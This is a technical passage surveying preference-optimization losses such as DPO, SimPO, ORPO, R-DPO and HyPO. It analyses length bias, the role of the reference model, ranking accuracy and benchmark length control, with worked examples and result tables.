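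$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\hat{r}(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat{r}(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right).$$

SamPO's margin, averaged over the random draws, equals the length-normalized margin multiplied by the length of the shorter response. Length normalization avoids the sampling noise but needs a much larger β. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a β of 10 with normalization corresponds to a β of 0.1 without it.

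Of the four corrections, open training recipes have adopted length normalization. Curci and colleagues used it in their experiments with pairs of writers and cite Lambert and others' work on Tülu 3 as evidence that it outperforms plain DPO and reduces length bias.

Even with equal token counts, the loss can still favor longer answers, because a policy can lengthen its answers by making the end token less likely. In the earlier example, halving a model's 1% chance of stopping at each step added 0.05 to the DPO margin of a pair with a 200-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, with β at 0.1. With SamPO, the same change adds 0.035 on average, so about 70% of the incentive remains. This may help explain why SamPO removed only part of the length growth on UltraFeedback and none of it on MultiPref. With LD-DPO at $a = 0.5$, the change adds 0.06, slightly more than with plain DPO. LD-DPO's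 shorter answers must therefore have some other cause, which the argument about surplus tokens doesn't cover.

Length normalization has a further side effect. If the normalized implicit reward matches the reward behind the labels up to a constant for each prompt, the policy multiplies the reference model's probability of a response by

$$e^{|y|\,(r(x,y) + c(x))/\beta}.$$

The length now appears in the exponent. If two equally good answers have $r + c = 0.2$ and β is 10, the one with 100 tokens becomes 7.4 times as likely, while the one with 200 tokens becomes 55 times as likely. Long bad answers also lose probability faster. So, unlike plain DPO, the length-normalized version at its exact optimum treats equally good answers differently depending on their length.

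### The corrections on one pair

To compare the methods, suppose again that training has raised every token's log-ratio by 0.05 and that the two responses have 200 and 100 tokens. The second column gives the value inside the logistic function when the longer response is chosen (reversing the labels changes its sign). β is 0.1, except in the length-normalized version, where its value makes no difference here.

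| Method | Value, longer chosen | Gradient weight, longer chosen | Gradient weight, shorter chosen | Setting to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | β |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.82 | β and α |
| LD-DPO, a = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | β and a |
| SamPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | β |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | β, on a new scale |

SamPO and length normalization remove the advantage that comes from the token count, and LD-DPO halves it. R-DPO leaves that advantage in place but adds a term that favours short answers, so it is the only one of the four that acts directly against a preference for length in the labels. However, the strength of this term can easily be set too high.

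Suppose the longer response won because its second half contains a warning the user needed. R-DPO applies a penalty of 1.0 for the extra 100 tokens regardless of their content. At the optimum, the policy raises the longer response's odds against the shorter one only if annotators would choose the longer one more than 73% of the time. LD-DPO gives the warning half weight because it comes late, but would give it full weight in the opening sentence. SamPO drops half of the longer response's tokens in each draw, so parts of the warning will often be missing. With length normalization, a ten-token warning makes up 5% of the average over a 200-token response, but would make up 10% over a 100-token response.

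None of these losses considers whether the prompt calls for a long answer. Bu and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this with a reward model that learns from the prompt how much length should count. According to Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the resulting policy's answers better than an uncorrected policy's 37% of the time and worse 28% of the time. The corrected policy's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261. These results come from a single run of reinforcement learning, not DPO.

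### Judging answers at equal length

A shorter answer can lose a comparison just because the judge favors long ones. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the answers. Unless the evaluation controls for length, a successful length correction can look like a loss of quality.

Park and colleagues controlled for length by comparing policies whose answers had the same average length. Dubois and colleagues introduced another control in 2024, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Their method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the question and the difference in length, then calculates the win rate as if the lengths were equal. Like R-DPO, it treats length as a separate contribution to the preference, but it estimates the size of that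 contribution from the judge's choices, whereas in R-DPO the developer sets it.

The length-controlled win rate only partly removes the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which a single model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers. Differences of a few points between training methods could therefore still be due to length. The regression also doesn't separate a preference for length itself from a preference for answers that contain more of what the user needed.

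A bigger limitation is that a win rate, as a single number, doesn't show whether the policy has become more confident, more flattering or more heavily formatted while its answers became shorter.

### Whether the bias moves elsewhere

The main objection to all these corrections is that features of answers are often correlated. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one spurious feature can make training exploit a correlated one instead, which they call reward bias substitution.

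Their main experiment used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
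|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the rate at which the model gave in to users didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes the model sound more confident.

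The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious harm that a multiple-choice test misses. It is less clear that the bias moved, since confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may simply have left the model less room to work out the facts, in which case the penalty removed something useful. Lamparth and colleagues' definition of harmful substitution doesn't separate these explanations, because it requires only that another spurious feature shifts and that the true reward falls.

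Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between reward and length for five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. When each corrected reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the length-controlled win rate fell for two models and rose for two. The same-prompt result matters for DPO because reward models often label its preference pairs, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

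### What the objection means for DPO

Lamparth and colleagues extend their argument to DPO by mathematics alone, without training a policy with DPO. For R-DPO, the core of the argument follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If $f(y)$ is any measurable property of an answer, such as the number of caveats, differentiating its average under $\pi^*$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[f(y)] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(y), |y|\big).$$

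Raising the per-token penalty makes properties associated with long answers rarer and those associated with short answers more common. It therefore lowers average quality if the policy's longer answers to a prompt tend to be better, and raises average quality if they tend to be worse.

The covariance depends on what the policy writes, so scores on a fixed set of benchmark answers generally can't reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models. They construct four reference models for which the same correction produces the same benchmark results, even if the benchmark has access to the true reward. After optimization, one policy improves without side effects, one improves with a side effect, one gets worse while another bias shifts, and one only gets worse. The proof requires benchmark answers from a different distribution than the reference model's. If they come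 from the reference model and β is known, reweighting them can in principle predict the outcome.

The proof also applies to DPO when someone edits the implicit reward after training. R-DPO and SamPO instead change the loss and train a new policy, and Lamparth and colleagues say only that they expect the same blind spot in these methods. The covariance formula is also better at predicting which properties will shift than how much they will shift, since the lengths on HH-RLHF ended up far from R-DPO's theoretical optimum.

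One such prediction is that a length penalty could favor sycophantic answers when the user is in the wrong. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. The GRPO runs showed no significant rise in sycophancy, but sycophancy there meant changing an answer under pressure, which is a different behavior.

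However, *Reward Bias Substitution* counts 12 of 30 published corrections as improving the policy's results without clear signs of failure. In one of these, by Liu and colleagues (2025, not the group that developed LD-DPO), DPO with labels from a corrected reward model raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%, with shorter answers. Even the correction by Huang and colleagues, which did poorly in some of the retests, had raised the win rate by 7 to 9.5 points when they used it to label pairs for DPO. Substitution is therefore a risk to test for, but it does not cancel the benefit of every correction.

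Testing for it requires comparing the corrected policy's answers with the uncorrected policy's. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and repeating the test with a second reference model. The test can detect changes only in the features it measures. Training on ties that differ in several features could reduce several biases at once, but it would need the same test. None of the 30 papers measured confidence, the feature that shifted in the GRPO experiment, in the corrected policy's own answers.

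## How the reference model's likelihoods affect what is learned

All the length corrections in the previous section keep the reference model, which has its own effect on the policy. The DPO loss can be low even when the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. A response's total probability depends heavily on its length, so this ranking isn't clearly a defect.

### A low loss with the wrong ranking

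With $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's gap (the reference margin), the DPO margin is

$$\text{margin} = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference margin is −10, so the reference model makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. Suppose also that training has raised the policy's margin from −10 to −2. The DPO margin is then $0.1 \times (-2 + 10) = 0.8$, and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.31, but the policy still makes the rejected response about 7 times as likely as the chosen one.

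Training keeps pushing the policy toward the correct ranking, but more and more weakly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})$. The table gives this threshold and the gradient weight that remains when the policy reaches it.

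| Reference margin | Loss needed, β = 0.1 | Weight there, β = 0.1 | Loss needed, β = 0.01 | Weight there, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| −30 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| −100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

A reference margin of −30 is enough to make the ranking very hard to reverse when β is 0.1, but makes it only slightly harder when β is 0.01.

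A policy that never reverses the ranking may still have learned exactly what the objective asks for. If a share $q$ of annotators prefer the chosen response, the optimal policy's gap is

$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $q$ at 69%, this gives $-10 + 8 = -2$, so the policy in the example is already optimal. The optimal policy would rank the chosen response first only if more than 73% of annotators preferred it.

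### How often DPO corrects a ranking

Chen and colleagues define a model's *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They don't propose it as a measure of quality, and it differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which compares the two responses after subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities.

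Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. To see why, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. When the Pythia model's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the policy made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

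They attribute this to the threshold above, but some of their own examples don't fit. In one pair, the chosen response is a long paragraph about VPN services and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference margin is −457.6, and the loss after training averaged 3.05 over three runs. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, so the policy had moved the wrong way on this one. A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a gradient weight of about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The two other hard pairs they print also ended with losses above 0.693. These rankings must have stayed wrong because of other pairs' influence on the shared parameters, not because the gradient faded.

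Chen and colleagues also compare four published models with ideal training, using pairs that four people had judged. The models ranked 40–42% of these pairs correctly, while the formula for $\Delta^*$ gave a median of 93–99% across five values of β. The ideal figures look too high. At the largest β, 10, even a unanimous vote (which they treat as 99.9%) adds only 0.7 to the log-likelihood gap between the two responses. That should leave ranking accuracy close to the reference model's, yet the lowest ideal figure for three of the four models is 90% or 91%. The finding that DPO corrects few rankings is therefore more reliable than the estimated difference between actual and ideal accuracy, which they call the "alignment gap".

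### Why longer chosen responses have negative reference margins

DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. If the average is −1.2 per token, a chosen response that is 10 tokens longer than the rejected one will have a reference margin of about −12, however good it is. Pairs with longer chosen responses should therefore be over-represented among those with negative reference margins.

Chen and colleagues don't count them directly, but they report ranking accuracy with and without length normalization. The table shows their figures for Llama 2 7B before any fine-tuning.

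| Dataset | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test pairs | 46.3% | 52.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation pairs | 42.1% | 53.0% |
| SHP, training pairs | 35.1% | 58.1% |
| SHP, test pairs | 23.8% | 44.9% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 77.9% | 93.6% |

A model whose likelihoods were unrelated to quality would score about 50%, so a score of 23.8% means that something systematically makes the chosen responses less likely than the rejected ones. Most of the shortfall disappears after dividing by length, so length is probably the main reason.

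Length alone roughly predicts the measured ranking accuracy on HH-RLHF, which is 46.3%. If the length differences within pairs follow a bell curve with the mean (3.9 tokens) and typical size (about 105 tokens) estimated earlier, the chosen response is longer in 51.5% of pairs. A model that always gave the longer response less probability would therefore rank 48.5% of pairs correctly.

A negative reference margin therefore does not necessarily mean that the chosen response is worse. There are very many ways to write a good paragraph about VPNs, and each has a tiny probability, while "You're welcome" is a single short string. A policy could write a helpful paragraph nearly every time and still give any particular paragraph a lower probability than the short reply.

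### Ignoring negative reference margins

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, treat the fading gradient as a fault and call it *premature satisfaction*. They found that a better reference model doesn't remove it. About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs still had a negative reference margin when the reference was a Llama 3 8B model already trained on those preferences with SimPO, which uses no reference model.

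Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

$$\text{margin}_{\text{HyPO}} = \beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

In the example, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (-2 - 0) = -0.2$ and the gradient weight rises from 0.31 to 0.55. Training on pairs with a positive reference margin is the same as in DPO.

The cleanest comparison of HyPO and DPO used the same Llama 3 8B SFT model as the starting point and reference for both, with β at 0.01. HyPO raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from DPO's 55.9% to 60.4%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 28.8%. DPO with an added SFT loss on the chosen responses, a simpler way to raise their probability, had a win rate of 26.1%.

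The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained reference model and requires an extra gap of 10 on every pair. For the same Llama model, this version reached 34.7%, so the clipping accounts for less than half of the gain over DPO. Yuan and colleagues write that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every other task they tested, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 5.0 and 3.2 points below DPO on the two Llama 3 models.

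HyPO may also favor length, because clipping gives more weight to pairs with negative reference margins, and in most of those pairs the chosen response may be the longer one. With β at 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −10 starts with a weight of 0.73, while one with a margin of +10 starts at 0.50. R-DPO instead reduces the weight of pairs with longer chosen responses.

The effect remains even when annotators are indifferent. Suppose two answers are equally good, each wins half the time, and the reference model gives the longer one a log-probability 10 lower than the shorter. DPO's average loss is lowest when the policy keeps this gap of −10. HyPO clips the reference margin only when the longer answer wins, so its average loss is lowest at a gap of −5. This raises the ratio of the longer answer's probability to the shorter one's by a factor of about 150, even though the answers are equally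 good.

The benchmark results are consistent with longer answers. In the clean test, the win rate rose by 6.6 points without length control and 4.5 points with it. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the full version raised the win rate from 31.4% to 47.9% without length control and from 35.1% to 38.9% with it. Yuan and colleagues report no answer lengths that would show whether answers did get longer. They acknowledge another risk, that HyPO will train more strongly on mislabeled pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly.

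### How strongly to hold the policy to the reference

A smaller β also makes rankings easier to reverse, without changing the loss. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with five values of β. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

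| β | Mistral 7B: win rate | Mistral 7B: ranking accuracy | Tülu 2 7B: win rate | Tülu 2 7B: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

DPO can therefore correct many rankings if β is small enough, so the difficulty that Chen and colleagues describe depends partly on β. But the policies with the highest ranking accuracy produced some of the worst answers. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern during a single training run of Pythia 2.8B, in which ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, and then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

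The best β for both models was well below the usual 0.1, but not far above the point where performance collapsed. Liu, Liu and Cohan traced part of this risk to individual tokens. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so the probabilities of a few tokens can still change enormously. Among frequent tokens in the Mistral model, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, and it lost more at smaller β. Answers generally became longer as a result, which fits the earlier calculation that DPO can lengthen answers through this token while raising the loss very little.

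### Using a stronger reference model

The reference model doesn't have to be the policy's starting point. Liu, Liu and Cohan also tried two stronger models as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, and report the best win rate over all values of β.

| Model in training | Its own SFT model as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
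| Mistral 7B | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

They conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. Tülu 2 is fine-tuned from Llama 2, so each model did best with a reference from its own family. But two models and two references are limited evidence for a general rule, and the gain for Tülu 2 is only 0.7 points on a benchmark of about 800 prompts.

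The larger gain may be a form of imitation. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 itself has a win rate of 20.6%, almost the same as the policy trained against it. The best β in that case was 1, a hundred times the best value with the SFT model as reference. When the policy and the reference model differ at the start of training, the initial margin is not zero. A high β then gives the most weight to pairs where the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one is higher under the reference model than under the policy, and training moves the policy towards the reference model's relative likelihoods. The policy would also acquire any biases in those likelihoods.

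### Updating the reference during training

Another option is to let the reference model follow the policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) proposed two versions of this, called TR-DPO (for "trust region"), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference model every τ steps. A soft update blends a fraction of them into the reference model at every step. A related method, sDPO, divides the data into parts and updates the reference model between them (*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

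In the running example, a hard update changes the reference margin from −10 to −2. This resets the DPO margin to zero and the gradient weight to 0.50, their values at the start of training. If training then adds another 0.8 to the DPO margin, the policy's gap becomes +6 and the ranking is correct. Updates are needed because the gradient weights shrink as the margins grow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes this need to a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss, but the DPO loss has no separate penalty that could do this.

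Gorbatovski and colleagues were mainly concerned that DPO moves probability to responses outside the dataset. They suspected that as the loss flattens, the policy gets stuck in a phase where both responses in a pair become less likely, and that updating the reference model might get it out. In a toy problem, plain DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO lowered it. With Llama 3 8B, they report that TR-DPO's win rate was 9.5 points higher than DPO's. Yuan and colleagues later compared the two methods on four Llama and Mistral models and found smaller gains, between 1.4 and 7.5 points in length-controlled win rate.

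Updating the reference model also loosens the constraint. If each of $k$ rounds reached its optimum for the same reward, the final policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\, e^{k r/\beta}$, the same policy that a single round with β/k would produce. Biases compound in the same way. In the earlier example, where annotators favored a feature 55% of the time, one round at a β of 0.1 raised the feature's share of answers from 50% to 88%, and a second would raise it to 98%.

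In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the result also depends on the path training takes. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher than DPO's at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. It isn't obvious that a smaller β would achieve this. The comparison used 150 provocative prompts and one 2.8-billion-parameter model.

### What the reference model contributes

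Subtracting the reference margin lets a policy keep a "wrong" ranking, but it also prevents a pair from being treated as misranked just because the chosen response is longer. Suppose two responses have 200 and 100 tokens, with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token. With the reference margin in the loss, the pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.50 whichever response is chosen. Without it, and with β = 0.1, the starting margin is −12 if the longer response is chosen and +12 if the shorter one is. The corresponding weights are almost 1 and about 0.000006, so nearly all the weight would fall on pairs with longer chosen responses.

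Liu, Liu and Cohan tested this by removing the reference model from the DPO loss without replacing it. They also tested a third loss, which subtracts the log-probability the SFT model assigns to the response when the prompt is omitted. They trained with all three losses from the same Mistral model, using the best β for each.

| Loss | Win rate | Ranking accuracy | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|
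| Before preference training | 7.6% | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 16.3% | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 12.8% | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 13.6% | 60.2% | 389 |

Without a reference model, the policy ranked more pairs correctly, but its answers were twice as long as DPO's and won less often. Even subtracting a probability computed without the prompt eliminated most of the extra length. That probability carries no information about whether a response answers the question, but it falls with each extra token, so much of the reference model's benefit seems to come from correcting for length. Methods that drop the reference model need another way to correct for it.

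## Training without a reference model

Three methods from 2024, CPO, ORPO and SimPO, train without a reference model. In its place, ORPO and SimPO average log-probabilities over tokens, and CPO and ORPO add an SFT term.

Dropping the reference model saves a modest amount of time and memory. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured about 20% less run time and 10% less GPU memory than with a standard implementation of DPO. They note that DPO could use as little memory if it ran the reference model separately from training.

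Meng and colleagues' main argument is that training should directly target a response's average log-probability per token, because generation roughly follows it. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy still gave the chosen response a lower average than the rejected one. The argument is only partly convincing, because only some decoding methods rank candidate answers by this average. Ordinary sampling picks one token at a time without comparing finished answers, and Meng and colleagues used sampling to generate their own AlpacaEval answers.

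Removing the reference model has two drawbacks. Pairs no longer start with a margin of zero, so a difference in length or wording can dominate the loss from the first step. The loss also no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### The three losses

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for machine translation. With $\Delta_\theta$ again for the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, its loss is

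$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The first term of the CPO loss is the DPO loss without the reference log-probabilities, and the second is the SFT loss on the chosen response. *InPars+* (2025), a paper on synthetic data for search systems, describes CPO as minimizing an upper bound on the DPO loss, with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model. "Uniform" has to mean that every complete response is equally likely, because otherwise the reference terms wouldn't cancel.

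With a uniform reference, the optimal policy gives equally good answers equal probability, whatever their length. Vastly more good answers are possible at 200 tokens than at 100, so almost all the probability would go to long answers.

SimPO avoids this by using averages, and has no SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

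The *target margin* γ is a lead that the chosen response has to exceed before the loss drops below 0.693.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. They had found that SFT on chosen responses alone also made the rejected responses more likely, at least in a model with 350 million parameters. ORPO therefore adds a penalty to SFT. With $p(y)$ for the exponential of the average log-probability per token, the loss is

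$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right).$$

When $p$ is small, the odds $p/(1-p)$ are close to $p$, and the second term is nearly SimPO with β at 1 and no target margin. The odds make a difference when the policy is confident, because they multiply the gradient by $1/(1-p)$, which is 1.6 at $p = 0.37$ and 10 at $p = 0.9$. (Hong and colleagues write that this factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but it does the opposite.)

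| Loss | Preference term is lowest when two equally good answers have | What restrains the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | the same probability ratio as under the reference model | the reference model, through β |
| CPO | equal total probability | the SFT term |
| SimPO | equal average log-probability | nothing in the loss |
| ORPO | equal average log-probability | the SFT term |

SimPO has no reference model, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of pretrained models to keep what they have learned. In ORPO, the SFT term dominates the loss because Hong and colleagues give the preference term a small weight, with λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

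### Why length normalization matters more here

Suppose that the chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 100 tokens averaging −0.9. The totals are −200 and −90, so the summed gap is −110, while the average gap is only −0.1. With β at 2 and a target margin of 1, the value inside SimPO's logistic function is

$$2 \times (-0.1) - 1 = -1.2.$$

The table compares this with the other losses at the start of training and gives the gradient weights with the labels reversed. For CPO and ORPO, it covers only the preference term.

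| Loss | Value, longer chosen | Gradient weight, longer chosen | Gradient weight, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | −11 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | −1.2 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| ORPO | −0.16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

In CPO, a preference pair gets full weight if annotators chose the longer answer and almost none if they chose the shorter one. A dataset in which long and short answers win equally often would therefore still train the policy to favor long ones. Without a reference model, the correction for length has to come entirely from length normalization.

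Averaging over tokens makes SimPO's target margin look smaller than it is. To bring the value from −1.2 to zero, the gap between the average log-probabilities has to rise from −0.1 to 0.5. The policy could do this by raising the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer by 0.3 and lowering that of every token in the rejected one by 0.3, which would widen the gap between their total log-probabilities by 90. DPO with β at 0.1 reaches a margin of 1 when the total gap has widened by 10.

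### SimPO's win rates and answer lengths

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and several other methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The base models went through SFT and then trained on UltraFeedback. The instruction-tuned models answered the same prompts, the reward model PairRM ranked their answers, and the models then trained on the ranked answers. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average answer length in characters.

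| Starting model | Before | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 8.4%, 914 | 15.1%, 1,477 | 9.8%, 1,827 | 14.7%, 1,475 | 21.5%, 1,868 |
| Mistral, instruct | 17.1%, 1,676 | 26.8%, 1,808 | 23.8%, 3,245 | 24.5%, 2,022 | 32.1%, 2,193 |
| Llama 3, base | 6.2%, 1,082 | 18.2%, 1,585 | 12.3%, 2,495 | 12.2%, 1,628 | 22.0%, 1,795 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 26.0%, 1,920 | 40.3%, 1,883 | 28.9%, 2,166 | 28.5%, 1,888 | 44.7%, 1,825 |

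(For CPO on the Llama 3 base model, another table in the paper gives 10.8%, probably because some rows were swapped.)

SimPO had the highest win rate in all four settings, 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO. The tuning somewhat favored SimPO, which could be tuned over 12 combinations of β and γ, compared with three values of β for DPO.

Meng and colleagues say that SimPO exploits length only minimally, which seems generous. SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, and on the Mistral base model they were twice as long as the SFT model's. They cite as evidence that SimPO's length-controlled win rate was consistently higher than its raw win rate, but for Mistral Instruct the raw rate was higher, at 34.8%.

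The ablation strongly indicates that length normalization is essential. Without it, the win rate on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data rose from 0.34 to 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO. On Mistral Instruct, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%, while answers became slightly shorter on AlpacaEval but 26% longer on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions. The smaller effect on length may be because chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths in the Mistral Instruct data. Setting the target margin to zero reduced the win rates less, to 16.8% for the base model and 30.9% for Instruct.

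The benefit of removing the reference model is less clear. Length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference model, reached 21.0% on the Mistral base model, almost the same as SimPO, but only 21.7% on Mistral Instruct.

### What the missing restraint costs

Removing the reference model's constraint would matter if the policy lost knowledge or skills that the preference data doesn't cover. Meng and colleagues measured this loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

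| Starting model | Before | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 67.4% | 64.6% | 50.7% |

The SFT term seems to preserve mathematical accuracy better than the reference model does. DPO has a reference model, yet its accuracy on the instruct model fell as far as SimPO's. In a later run with better preference labels, adding an SFT term to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

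After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported that the models did worse on tests of specific abilities. Experiments then showed that a higher learning rate improved chat scores but caused forgetting on GSM8K and on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. So in SimPO, the learning rate partly controls how far the model moves from its starting point, as β does in DPO.

### The URSLA shortcut

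Length normalization may create a new problem. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a length-normalized loss can fall because poor answers become shorter, without the policy learning what is wrong with them. The paper calls this the "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion" (URSLA) shortcut.

The argument starts from a conjecture about the average uncertainty per token,

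$$u(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

For at least some coherent responses, $u$ falls as the response gets longer, because later tokens are easier to predict from what came before. Gupta and colleagues found this trend in UltraFeedback responses with both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The loss falls when a rejected response becomes more uncertain, so by the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial|y_l|} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u(y_l)}}_{<0}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial u(y_l)}{\partial|y_l|}}_{<0} > 0.$$

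Shortening a rejected response therefore lowers the loss.

For example, suppose a rejected answer has 100 tokens, with an average log-probability of −1.2 over the first 50 and −0.8 over the rest. Keeping only the first half lowers the overall average from −1.0 to −1.2, which with β at 2 raises the value inside SimPO's logistic function by 0.4. This shortcut depends on length normalization, because with summed log-probabilities the same cut would raise the total from −100 to −60 and increase the loss.

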